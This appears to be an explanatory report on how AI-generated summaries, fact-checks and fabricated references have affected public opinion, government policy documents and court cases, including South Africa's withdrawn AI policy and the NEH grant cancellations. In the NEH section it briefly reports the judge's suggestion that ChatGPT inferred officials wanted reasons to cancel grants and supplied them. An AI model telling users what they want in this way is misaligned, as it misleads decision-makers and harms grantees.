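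The table gives the average shift towards the summary's position on a six-point scale, compared with people who saw no summary.

| Outcome | Benefits summary | Harms summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Views on policy | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

The statistically significant shifts ranged from a fifth to slightly more than a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small for one person but could matter across millions of searches. Xu and colleagues report that summaries influenced all three outcomes, but only the harms summaries had a clear effect on policy. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not significant, so it is too early to say that warnings of harm persuade people more.

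Placement mattered less. Harms summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes 0.26 points further than those in the middle. For benefits summaries, the difference was 0.15 points and not significant. Placement had no significant effect on intentions or policy views.

Everything in the summaries also appeared in the results below them, so selection and emphasis were enough to shift opinion. But no participants saw a one-sided summary written by a person, so the experiment can't show whether AI authorship added to the effect. Participants also couldn't click on the results, and they answered the questions straight after reading. A council member who debates the issue with colleagues for a week before voting might reach a different conclusion.

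### Fact-checks that mislabel true claims

People also use AI to check individual claims in political arguments. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It labelled four true headlines false and expressed uncertainty about the other 13.

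The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Fact-checks written by people raised it by 18 percentage points. Automatically displayed ChatGPT checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a difference that chance could explain. The harm was clearer for some headlines. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points.

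Other participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts. Those who looked were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false. Looking may not have caused this, because people may have asked for a check mainly when they already found a headline plausible. DeVerna and colleagues accept that this comparison can't establish cause.

The experiment also does not show that people respond worse to AI than to human fact-checkers when both are right. The human checks worked mostly by raising belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT seldom confirmed that those headlines were true. The model is also old, and a current system that searches the news would probably confirm many more true headlines. But if such a system rarely makes mistakes, people may have less reason to doubt the ones it does make.

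On the social network X, users can ask Grok, xAI's model, to judge a post during an argument. The person asking often has a side, chooses the wording and shows the answer to opponents and onlookers. DeVerna and colleagues measured how individuals responded to headlines the researchers had chosen, so we can't infer from their results whether such a reply ends a dispute or changes an opponent's mind. The results do give some reason to worry that if Grok calls a true claim false, some onlookers may stop believing it without opening a source.

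### What officials say they want

*GenAI* (Burlacu) describes an experiment in which 813 Italian policymakers chose between ways of producing an evidence synthesis. Respondents imagined that they had three months and a fixed budget to develop a policy proposal, then made eight choices between pairs of options, as set out in the registered plan, *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* (Bazzoli, 2025).

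| Synthesis | Delivery time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 2 weeks to 2 months | €1,000 to €4,000 |
| Written by AI | 1 day to 2 weeks | €250 to €2,000 |
| Written by AI, reviewed by experts | 1 week to 1 month | €500 to €3,000 |

The policymakers strongly disliked syntheses produced by AI alone, even when they were cheaper and faster. They preferred AI with expert review to both alternatives, after accounting for cost and delivery time. Half of the respondents were due to see a version that described the AI as validated, meaning that someone had compared its outputs with those of human experts. This description made people more willing to accept both forms of AI. Burlacu's abstract gives the direction of these preferences but not their size.

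The team planned to contact 13,000 policymakers, so the 813 who took part may be about 6 per cent of those invited, and people interested in research were probably more likely to reply. More importantly, the participants chose between descriptions of syntheses and never read one. Their answers show that they value expert review, but not whether an official with a deadline would ask what the experts had checked or notice if the experts had corrected only the prose.

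*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), another choice experiment, gives some reason for doubt. The size of a programme's effect, its feasibility and its fit with the local context influenced policymakers most, while the evaluation method, statistical significance and sample size had little influence. An official with these priorities might be drawn to a 40 per cent reduction in fires and care little that the study covered only 60 flats.

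Studies of policy staff mostly record how they use AI and what they think of it. UNSW's *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (2025) reports that Australian staff use AI to summarise documents and generate ideas, sometimes without permission. Colleagues who don't know that AI helped write a briefing are unlikely to check it for AI errors. *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis* (2026), a study of British think tanks, found that analysts knew the risks and worried most that the quality of their analysis would decline. Some also worried about the lack of concrete policies on AI use.

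Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* reports that 41.9 per cent of the UK public servants it surveyed had encountered errors caused by AI at work. This counts only errors that somebody noticed, so a low figure could mean either that the tools were accurate or that people weren't checking their output.

In *Usable Is Not Enough*, 63 people briefly tried an AI review tool and then rated how much they trusted its summaries without further human checking. About 35 per cent gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, and 30 per cent gave 1 or 2. These ratings don't measure whether people would check the summaries in practice, since someone who gives a low rating may still use a summary unchecked when short of time.

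### What officials have been seen to do

A trial at the Central Bank of Ireland was closer to real work. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, let 143 staff choose between a document task and a data task, and randomly gave some of them an application based on GPT-4o. The document task involved answering questions about an insurer's published report. Staff with AI scored an average of 2.21 out of 4 and took 33 minutes, compared with 1.89 and 50 minutes for those without it. On the data task, staff with AI scored 12 per cent lower than those without it and saved no time.

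Part of the gain on documents may come from longer answers. On two questions, at least a quarter of the answers from staff without AI amounted to "yes" or "no", which earned at most 1 point out of 4. The AI usually supplied more detail. AI users did worse on questions that required collecting information from different parts of the report, a skill that literature reviews also depend on.

The trial didn't observe whether staff checked the AI's output. In a later survey, which 51 people answered, half of the AI users said they combined the AI's response with their own knowledge, and a third said they used it directly as their final answer. Many participants also reported comparing responses with their own reading of the document. The lower scores on the data task show that errors remained in the final answers, but we can't tell whether staff didn't look for them or looked and missed them.

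Two studies observed checking more directly. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) tracked mouse movements in a field experiment with people screening proposals. Those who engaged more deeply with the AI's recommendations to reject a proposal overruled them more often, especially when the AI gave reasons in prose. This shows scrutiny, but overruling the AI is only useful when the AI is wrong. Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the activity logs of 77 people whose AI assistant gave them planted misinformation. Those who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and to start without reading the task properly. Neither study tested officials preparing a decision.

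The results from online participants should apply only partly to officials. Officials know more about their subject, and their names may be attached to the result, which should make them more careful, but deadlines should make them less so. The AI output used in experiments also contains far more errors than a good tool would produce, and people who see an error every few minutes may stay more alert than someone who has seen none for a month. The finding that people check more when checking is easy seems likely to hold in a ministry, though the percentages will probably differ.

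Bean and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public, some of whom used AI models while others used their ordinary resources. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people using their ordinary resources. A department therefore can't tell from a tool's accuracy alone how accurate its staff will be when they use it.

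None of these studies measured how often officials check AI output in their normal work, or how often the checking succeeds. A department could measure both without much difficulty. It could give half its staff AI-written briefings with source passages beside each claim and the other half briefings with explanations, plant one known error in each briefing, and log which sources people open. If the difference between the groups were as large as Irons and colleagues' figures imply, a trial with about 30 officials in each group would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. If the difference were half as large, the trial would need about 125 in each group. The organisers would have to remove the planted errors before any briefing reached a minister.

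## Official documents that relied on invented material

Governments that publish invented references usually learn about them from someone else. South Africa's draft AI policy is an unusually well-documented case because the officials responsible had to explain it to Parliament.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies began work on the policy in 2024. The 86-page draft proposed an AI Ethics Board, an AI Safety Institute and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI. Cabinet approved it for public comment after sittings on 25 March and 1 April 2026. The department published it in the Government Gazette on 10 April and gave the public until 10 June to respond, according to SAnews.

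Tyronne McCrindle directs Article One, a group that campaigns for public participation in government. He recalls in *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight* that he was asking the minister for a longer comment period when he learned that the reference list named a journal that doesn't exist. He looked more closely and found six sources that seemed fabricated. When the minister's office would not commit to an extension, he wrote back about the references on 24 April. The news site News24 published its own findings the next day.

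News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) covered all 67 references and gave five examples of invented ones. One cited the "AI Policy Journal", which the reporters could not find. The other four cited articles in real journals. Editors at two of those journals confirmed that they had never published the article, and the editor of a third could not find it. An editor can search the journal's own archive, so these replies are stronger evidence than a failed database search. News24 also quoted Johan Fourie, an economic historian who searched for three of the references without finding them. He then asked an AI tool, which also failed to find them, though its answer added little to his own search.

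Six is a minimum, because News24 could not settle the status of every reference. The matching count from Article One adds little support for that figure, because McCrindle was following up a tip and the published accounts do not establish whether he and the reporters worked independently.

The department at first told News24 that it was reviewing "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy's substance or direction. On 26 April, a day after the article appeared, Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the policy's credibility. He thought the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

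A month later, Malatsi and his officials appeared before a parliamentary committee. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, the department had suspended two officials, who acknowledged that ChatGPT had been used to edit the document. Nobody had disclosed this during drafting. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, also pointed to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair asked whether the fictitious references came from it, she would not confirm this because the investigation was still open.

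The Chilean explanation fits badly with the examples that News24 published. Four of the five invented titles mention South Africa and the fifth mentions Africa, which would be odd in a Chilean document. ChatGPT could have adapted Chilean references to the new subject during editing, but then the false titles would come from ChatGPT. The admission doesn't establish where the fabricated references came from, since a model can edit a document that already contains them.

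Malatsi later described how his office had missed the fabricated references. "We didn't interrogate the bibliography," he said, as quoted in iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. His office had commented extensively on the policy's content but assumed that officials would declare any reliance on AI. He concluded that using AI in research or drafting is unethical only when people don't declare it. Disclosure would have given reviewers a reason to look harder at the references. But it would not have made the references real, and News24 found the fabrications without it. Checking every reference would have caught them whether a person or AI had written them.

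A gazette notice dated 12 June formally withdrew the policy, according to the technology news site ITWeb. Malatsi appointed seven unpaid outside experts, chaired by University of the Witwatersrand professor Benjamin Rosman, to review the policy's positions, evidence and references. The department still does the drafting. In May it planned to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027. By September, the aim was to have a draft before Cabinet by the end of March 2027, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026), which reported on an interview with Malatsi. The drafting team had until 30 November to deliver its text to the minister, and the public will not see it until Cabinet approves it for comment, according to *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026).

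iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* reports that on 17 November the official responsible for the policy told the parliamentary committee she had no mandate to lead the briefing on the redraft. The World Bank cited the policy's withdrawal when it left South Africa off a map of countries with a national AI strategy.

### A second South African case

The South African immigration department's revised white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees had a higher proportion of bad references, and Cabinet had already approved it as policy. News24 found apparent fabrications in 102 of the 148 references, according to Briefly News. Some of the faulty references gave real titles with the wrong authors or dates, so the 102 may include real works cited incorrectly as well as works that don't exist.

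According to The Citizen's *Two Home Affairs officials suspended after AI 'hallucinations' found in policy paper*, the department believed that someone had generated the references and attached them "after the fact", because the text never cites them. If so, removing the list would not affect the white paper's argument. But it would also mean that readers cannot trace the paper's factual claims, and that Cabinet approved a document whose listed sources played no part in its writing.

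In *Home Affairs suspends two officials over use of AI "hallucinations"*, the Department of Home Affairs announced the suspension of a chief director and a director. It also hired one law firm to run the disciplinary process and another to review every policy document the department had produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Deloitte in Australia and Canada

In August 2025, the *Australian Financial Review* raised concerns about a report that the consultancy Deloitte had written for Australia's employment department. Academics alleged that it contained invented references and quotations. According to the news site iAfrica, Deloitte told the Australian finance department that generative AI had caused errors in the footnotes and reference list. One invented quotation was presented as coming from a court judgment. The report had passed the firm's own quality checks,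 according to TechCentral, which suggests that those checks did not include opening the sources. The partner responsible was later due to leave the firm, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*.

Reports disagree about the size of Deloitte's refund. iAfrica reported that Deloitte returned $290,000 of its $440,000 fee, while TechCentral mentioned only a partial refund. The fee was in Australian dollars, and A$440,000 was worth about US$290,000 at the time, so iAfrica's figure is probably the whole fee converted into US dollars. The employment department described the repayment as the final instalment of the contract.

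In November 2025, The Independent, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, found false citations in a 526-page healthcare report that Deloitte had written for the Canadian province. Deloitte said it had used AI for a small number of citations, corrected them and stood by its recommendations. According to local reporting, the report cost almost 1.6 million Canadian dollars, so iAfrica's figure of $1.2 million appears to be in US dollars. The province has since changed its contract terms to require disclosure of AI use.

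### Other governments and public bodies

The Trump administration's Make America Healthy Again report on children's health, published in May 2025, cited studies that don't exist and attached the wrong authors and journals to others. The *Washington Post* found that some of the report's web addresses contained a tag that ChatGPT adds to its citations. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the errors "formatting issues", and a revised version appeared within hours.

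ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained AI-generated errors in their sources. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect. That is about 5 per cent, compared with at least 9 per cent of references in South Africa's draft AI policy. The two figures don't measure the same fault, since an incorrect footnote may cite a real document with the wrong title or address.

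Newfoundland and Labrador had a second case in 2025. Its education accord, a long-term plan for schools, contained at least 15 citations to works that the broadcaster CBC could not find. One was a film that appears as a made-up example in a Canadian university's citation guide. A language model could have reproduced the example from its training text, but a careless person could also have copied it. The education department acknowledged a small number of potential errors and promised to correct the online version.

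In Norway, the municipality of Tromsø used a report with invented sources to support a proposal to close schools. The local newspaper *iTromsø* found in March 2025 that 11 of the 18 sources did not seem to exist. The municipality admitted that staff had used AI and suspended the process. The problem may have been discovered before councillors voted because families near the affected schools had a direct interest in whether the research was real.

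In 2025, local authorities in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, partly on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence report referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the force had not used AI. In January 2026 he corrected himself and attributed the error to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He retired that month, after the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him.

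The table compares these documents by how far each had gone and what followed.

| Document | Stage reached | Who found the error | Level failed | Remedy | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African AI policy | Public comment | Article One and News24 | Existence | Withdrawn for redrafting | Admitted in editing |
| South African immigration white paper | Approved by Cabinet | News24, by Briefly News' account | Existence and description | Suspensions and a wider review | Suspected by the department |
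| Deloitte, Australia | Published | Academics and reporters | Existence | Corrected, with a partial refund | Admitted |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland | Published | Reporters | Existence | Corrected | Admitted for some citations |
| US children's health report | Published | Reporters | Existence and description | Revised within hours | Suspected, with traces in links |
| ENISA threat report | Published | University researchers | Existence or description | Public admission | Admitted |
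| Newfoundland education accord | Published | Reporters | Existence | Correction promised | Suspected |
| Tromsø school report | Before the vote | Reporters | Existence | Process suspended | Admitted |
| West Midlands Police report | Used in a decision | MPs and reporters | Existence | Correction to MPs | Admitted |

### Proof, admission and suspicion

The evidence in these cases is weaker than a saved chat log, which would prove that an AI system had produced a particular false reference. Several bodies admitted using AI, but an admission usually covers only part of the work. South African officials acknowledged that ChatGPT was used in editing, and Deloitte acknowledged that AI played a role in some of its Canadian citations. Readers cannot tell from either statement whether AI also helped write the conclusions.

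The tags in the US report's links are good evidence that someone copied those links from ChatGPT. They don't establish who copied them, or whether ChatGPT also wrote the sentences that the links support. Where a body hasn't admitted using AI and left no such traces, as with the Newfoundland education accord, it is reasonable to suspect AI because the references look like typical fabrications. But people invented references before ChatGPT, so accusing a named official requires better evidence than that resemblance.

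Institutions also have reasons to prefer some explanations. Blaming AI can make a failure to check sound like a technical fault, and blaming "formatting issues" can make an invented study sound like a minor typographical error. Naming two officials can draw attention away from everyone else who approved the text. South African MPs repeatedly made this last point, and Malatsi accepted that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

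The remedy depends on the explanation. A declaration form would be enough if undisclosed AI use were the only problem. But if nobody in the approval process opens the references, a false one that an honest official unknowingly copies from someone else's report will still get through. This would have happened if the Chilean document had been the source of the false reference.

### Who detects errors

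Outsiders found the errors in almost all of these cases. According to iAfrica, Malatsi told Parliament that his department had discovered its fabricated references only after the media reported them. By then the draft had passed through the department and Cabinet. News24 had less authority than either to demand the drafters' notes, but it looked up the references.

Internal checks can succeed without entering the public record, because a false reference that a reviewer deletes from a draft is rarely reported. The public cases are therefore mostly failures, and they don't show how often checks work. A department could fill this gap by recording how many false references its reviewers catch before publication, which would also help it judge whether the reviews were worth their cost.

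Reporters and campaigners could check these documents only because they included reference lists. If the South African department had published the same policy without one, they would have had no invented journal to find. Officials might therefore be tempted to publish fewer references, which would reduce embarrassment and make it almost impossible to detect claims that their sources don't support. Readers have reason to treat a missing reference list as a fault in itself.

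Publishing the evidence before a decision gives critics a chance to change the outcome. McCrindle wrote to the minister two weeks after the draft policy appeared, with almost seven weeks of the comment period left, so the government could withdraw the draft before it had legal effect. In the West Midlands case, the force explained its error only after supporters had missed the match.

McCrindle also wanted more time for comments, so the discovery helped his cause. That is a reason to check his claim, but the journal editors' replies made his motives irrelevant. People with an interest in the outcome are often the ones willing to look up 67 references. Because they tend to check documents they dislike, an invented source in a popular policy may go unnoticed for longer.

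Nearly all the faults that outsiders found involved sources that did not exist or were misdescribed. Reporters can establish within a day that a journal never published an article, and readers need no expertise to understand the story. Showing that a real article does not support a claim takes longer, and people may dispute the interpretation. Official documents could therefore misuse real sources more often than they cite invented ones, yet the misuse could receive far less news coverage.

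### Replacing the reference and keeping the conclusion

Deloitte and the White House republished their documents with corrected references. They could correctly argue that a claim can be true even if its reference is false, and withdrawing a 500-page health plan over a few garbled footnotes could delay useful work. Whether replacing a reference is a sound correction depends on whether the evidence informed the original work or was added afterwards.

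Suppose the analyst in the made-up heater review read a real fire-service study, based a sentence on it, and then asked an AI tool to polish the text. The tool changed the study's title and authors. Restoring the original reference is a sound correction, because the study came before the claim and the analyst's notes can prove it.

If the model wrote "switches cut fires by 40 per cent" and cited a study that does not exist, an analyst might respond to a complaint by searching for a real paper that agrees. The new footnote would pass a check that the source exists, and might also pass a check that it supports the claim. But because the analyst looked only for agreement, no result of the search could have counted against the claim.

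Searching for a supportive study, like rerunning an AI review until it returns "supported", proves little. If researchers have published 30 independent studies of a useless measure, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a benefit, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one did. A reader who thought a measure had a 50 per cent chance of working should therefore raise that only to about 56 per cent after finding a supportive study.

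A correction that replaces one false reference with several real ones can be a warning sign. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who had exposed errors in Deloitte's Australian report, noticed that the corrected version sometimes did this. He inferred that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. Deloitte could have answered him by producing notes or drafts from before publication. Without them, his inference seems fair, though an author might also add sources out of caution after a public embarrassment.

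The speed of a correction can also indicate whether anyone reconsidered the document's conclusions. An editor can correct a misspelled author's name or restore a lost link within hours. Searching the research on children's health, reading the results and reconsidering the conclusions would take much longer. The US report was revised so quickly that there was time to fix its bibliography but not to re-examine its argument.

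In its first response, the South African department claimed that the false references did not affect the policy's substance. This may have been partly true, since a proposal to set up an ethics board can rest on law, consultation and political judgement without citing a journal article. But if the references played no part in the proposals, the list misled the public about how officials had reached them, and if the references did support the proposals, officials should have reconsidered those proposals after losing that support. In either case, Fourie was right to tell News24 that doubts would now spread to the credibility of the whole document.

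An invented fact can also be a sign that officials had already made up their minds. In her response to the police inspectorate's review of the West Midlands case, the home secretary said that the force had looked for evidence to support banning the fans instead of following the evidence it had. Replacing the imaginary West Ham match with a real one would not have corrected the way the force chose its evidence.

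To keep its conclusion honestly, an agency that can't find the original source for a claim can remove the claim, search again with terms that could turn up contrary studies, and have someone who did not write the document decide whether the conclusion still holds. It should then publish the old sentence, the new one and the reason for the change. A new search will often require at least a change of wording, because real studies rarely report exactly what a model invented. If the agency replaces every reference without changing any sentences, readers have good reason to suspect that someone chose the evidence to fit the text.

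### Why the cases can't be counted

These incidents establish that invented material can pass through a consultancy, a ministry or a cabinet. They can't be used to estimate how many official documents contain it. The number of cases that become public depends on three things:

known cases = documents published × share with invented material × share of those that someone exposes

Suppose governments publish 10,000 reports in a year, 1 per cent contain invented references, and outsiders expose 2 per cent of the faulty ones. The public will hear of two cases. If those cases prompt more people to check and the exposure rate rises to 10 per cent, the public will hear of ten the next year, even if the quality of the reports hasn't changed. Cheap citation checkers could have the same effect.

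Reporters also choose cases that make good stories, such as an AI policy with AI-written references. A drainage plan with the same fault may go unread. Documents that matter to organised groups or appear in widely read languages probably also get more attention.

The cases also cannot show whether AI has made official sourcing worse overall. That would require a comparison with official documents from before language models, which had sourcing faults too. Audits of research papers have made such a comparison and found a rise in fabricated references, but civil servants and consultants work under different rules and without journal editors. AI could also be reducing some faults, for instance by helping analysts find sources for claims they would previously have left unsourced.

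The Home Affairs review in South Africa covers every policy document in a period, not just those that attracted complaints, so it could show how often one department's documents relied on invented material. But it begins on the day ChatGPT became available, so it cannot compare that rate with the rate before. If the law firm also checked a sample of documents from 2018 to 2022 by the same rules, the department could find out how much had changed.

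## Court rulings and rules on verification

Deloitte and the White House decided how to correct their own reports. An agency has less freedom once somebody challenges its decision in court, because a judge decides whether its reasons were good enough and will usually ignore reasons it adds later. Review organisations, governments and parliaments also have rules on AI or false evidence, but few of these rules require anyone to open a source.

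### The arbitrary-and-capricious test

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, US federal courts must set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained the test in *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety. An agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for what it does. It fails the test if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to be explained by a difference of opinion.

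The judge doesn't decide whether the policy is good. She might think automatic shut-off switches are an excellent idea and still strike down the heater rule if the agency's only evidence of fewer fires is an article about unattended hours. She might also uphold a rule based on weak evidence if the agency admitted the weakness and gave a sensible reason for acting anyway.

Courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. The agency's lawyers therefore can't defend the heater rule with a better study they find during the lawsuit, whereas Deloitte could simply replace its references. The agency would normally have to reconsider the rule, taking the new study into account.

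The agency also has to give the court the whole record. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a ruling on cancelled humanities grants, defines the whole record as everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. That definition is wide enough to cover the prompts given to an AI tool and its answers.

A false reference doesn't automatically invalidate an agency's decision. The Act requires courts to consider whether an error caused harm, so a judge could overlook one invented article in a list of 40 sound ones. The same article would matter far more if the agency had cited only a few.

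### Seven citations in Hennepin County v. HHS

Congress set up the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in 2009 to fund local projects. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a new policy for the program, halfway through a five-year funding cycle. According to Georgetown Law (2026), which tracks the case, the policy makes grants conditional on abstinence-only sex education and prohibits "gender ideology" and diversity practices. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex-education organisation sued in July.

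Judge Christopher Cooper ruled on 19 August. The department had cited seven journal articles to support its requirements. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) reported that two appeared to be invented and three were not in the journals the department named. The two that appeared to be invented fail the existence check. The other three fail at least the description check, since they may be real papers from other journals or may not exist.

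HealthDay treats references to nonexistent articles as a hallmark of AI and mentions earlier suspicions about the "Make America Healthy Again" report. But the legal test doesn't require proof that AI was involved, because an agency that relies on a nonexistent article lacks the evidence it cites, whether a model or an official made the article up.

The false citations were only part of the case against the policy, though the headlines made them sound decisive. Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, quotes the opinion as finding the policy likely arbitrary and capricious, and mentions both the citations and criteria that the department had not explained. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet unsympathetic to the ruling, stresses a different ground in *Obama Judge Blocks Trump Effort to Redirect Teen Pregnancy Funds*, that the department could not impose criteria Congress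 did not intend. Common Dreams, a left-leaning outlet, also quotes the judge on the evidence about abstinence-only programmes.

Even if all seven articles had been genuine, the objection about Congress's intentions would have remained. The department could have better answered the charge that it had not justified its choices, but it would probably still have been in difficulty. The case therefore does not prove that two invented references are enough to overturn a federal policy.

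According to Cooper's opinion, the department's position is that the money should go only to programmes promoting abstinence and "body literacy", a term he calls nebulous. A new administration may change an agency's policy, but it has to explain the change. In *Plaintiffs Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the plaintiffs pointed out that the department did not deny that it adopted a new policy mid-cycle or that it introduced the policy abruptly.

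Government lawyers have since tried to limit the ruling's reach. Their brief in a separate family-planning case, *Defendants Combined Reply re Motion to Dismiss* (2026), has a section headed "Hennepin County Illustrates What This Case Lacks". It argues that a court should judge a challenge to a policy document by the document's text, and that the plaintiffs' claims are premature because every harm they fear depends on how the policy is applied in the future. If judges accept this, they might not examine the evidence behind some policies until somebody loses a grant.

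The ruling is also preliminary. To win a preliminary injunction, plaintiffs must show that they are likely to succeed, that they face harm a later judgment could not repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour them. "Likely arbitrary and capricious" is therefore a prediction about the final judgment. *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) granted the request only in part and lasts until Cooper decides the case.

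On 2 September the plaintiffs asked the court to hold the programme's funds, presumably because unspent money might have become unavailable when the federal financial year ended on 30 September. The department opposed the request on 11 September. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 16 September, includes no appeal, but the government has 60 days from the order, until mid-October, to file one.

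### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

Anyone could look up the references at issue in Hennepin County, but in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the people affected could not tell that officials had used AI.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, museums and public programmes. In April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, were cancelled within days. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the process. NEH staff had rated grants made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those marked "not applicable".

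He pasted short descriptions of the projects into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI and didn't know what definition ChatGPT applied. Neither man read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial culture. It also answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws and for the preservation of Boston Pops concert recordings. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that the men wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is possible, but the wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers, because "at all" covers even a slight connection, and almost any humanities project has one to somebody's culture.

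Fox combined the staff ratings and ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet with a column headed "DEI Rationale", and gave it to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written many of the rationales. He noticed that some made no sense and asked DOGE to spare those grants, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and he had no power to act on the errors. DOGE staff then sent the termination letters with McDonald's signature typed at the bottom.

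According to the letters, the grantees' projects no longer served the agency's needs and priorities. The letters didn't mention ChatGPT. When the grantees sued, the government produced 27 documents as its complete record, none of which showed that anyone had used AI. McMahon ordered a fuller search, which turned up about 3,700 more. Reporters had used a published bibliography to find South Africa's false references, but these grantees needed a court order to learn what material there was to check.

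McMahon ruled for the grantees in May 2026, finding that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantee of free speech and discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, partly because recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether her court could hear such claims about grants. The ruling therefore sets no precedent on how accurate an AI tool must be.

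The lists included 1,057 grants marked as related to DEI. The judge mocked several of ChatGPT's answers but wrote that their coherence did not matter, because the officials had set out to cancel grants for the ideas those grants seemed to express. The cancellations would therefore have been unlawful even if every classification had been accurate.

#### Why the officials owned the answers

The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. It said Fox had used the tool only to draw out the context of the grants, and Fox described the answers as an intermediate step. The government also argued that the dispute was really about contracts and belonged in another court, that it had no duty to subsidise every kind of speech, and that McDonald had made the final decision.

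McMahon rejected the attempt to separate the officials from the tool and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, decided what would count against a grant, and adopted the answers. The government could not name one case in which Fox had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. When lawyers questioned Fox about individual answers, he defended them. McMahon added that every lawyer punished for filing invented citations could have offered the same excuse.

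Her reasoning seems right, and most of it would apply to an agency with lawful aims. Whoever chooses the question and acts on the answer is responsible for the result, just as an official who relies on a faulty scale is responsible for the weight she reports. The point about Fox's lack of disagreement also gives other agencies a useful test. If a tool is wrong about 5 per cent of items, staff who carefully check 1,000 answers should reject around 50. If their log shows no rejections, either the tool was extraordinarily good or nobody was really checking.

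According to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the judgment permanently bars the government from giving effect to the cancellations. The lead plaintiff, ACLS, told its members that the government appealed on 6 July but must still comply while the appeal proceeds. The appeal court could uphold the result solely because DOGE lacked authority, without addressing ChatGPT.

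### Rules for people who write reviews

Guidance for reviewers is meant to prevent the damage that court rulings address only afterwards. In 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence issued a joint position statement on AI. Between them, the four organisations publish systematic reviews in medicine, nursing, social policy and the environment. The statement supports RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), a longer set of recommendations for reviewers, tool developers, publishers and funders. RAISE was revised in 2025 and has three parts, which cover recommended practice, building and evaluating tools, and choosing and using them.

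Under the joint statement, authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They may use AI only if they can show that it will not compromise the review's methods or integrity, and a person must oversee it. They must also report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is relevant or how likely it is to be biased.

The duty to justify a tool is the most demanding of these because it requires evidence that the tool works on the task at hand. A team could cite the otto-SR results to support AI screening of medical abstracts. Those results would be weaker support for AI screening of council reports, so the team should probably test the tool on some reports that people have already screened.

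The duty to report has a gap because people who use a chat tool only to polish their prose are not asking it for a judgement, and so may see nothing to declare. But a fake reference entered Topaz's commentary during this kind of polishing, and South African officials admitted using ChatGPT to edit their draft policy. A safer rule would cover any tool that can alter the reference list.

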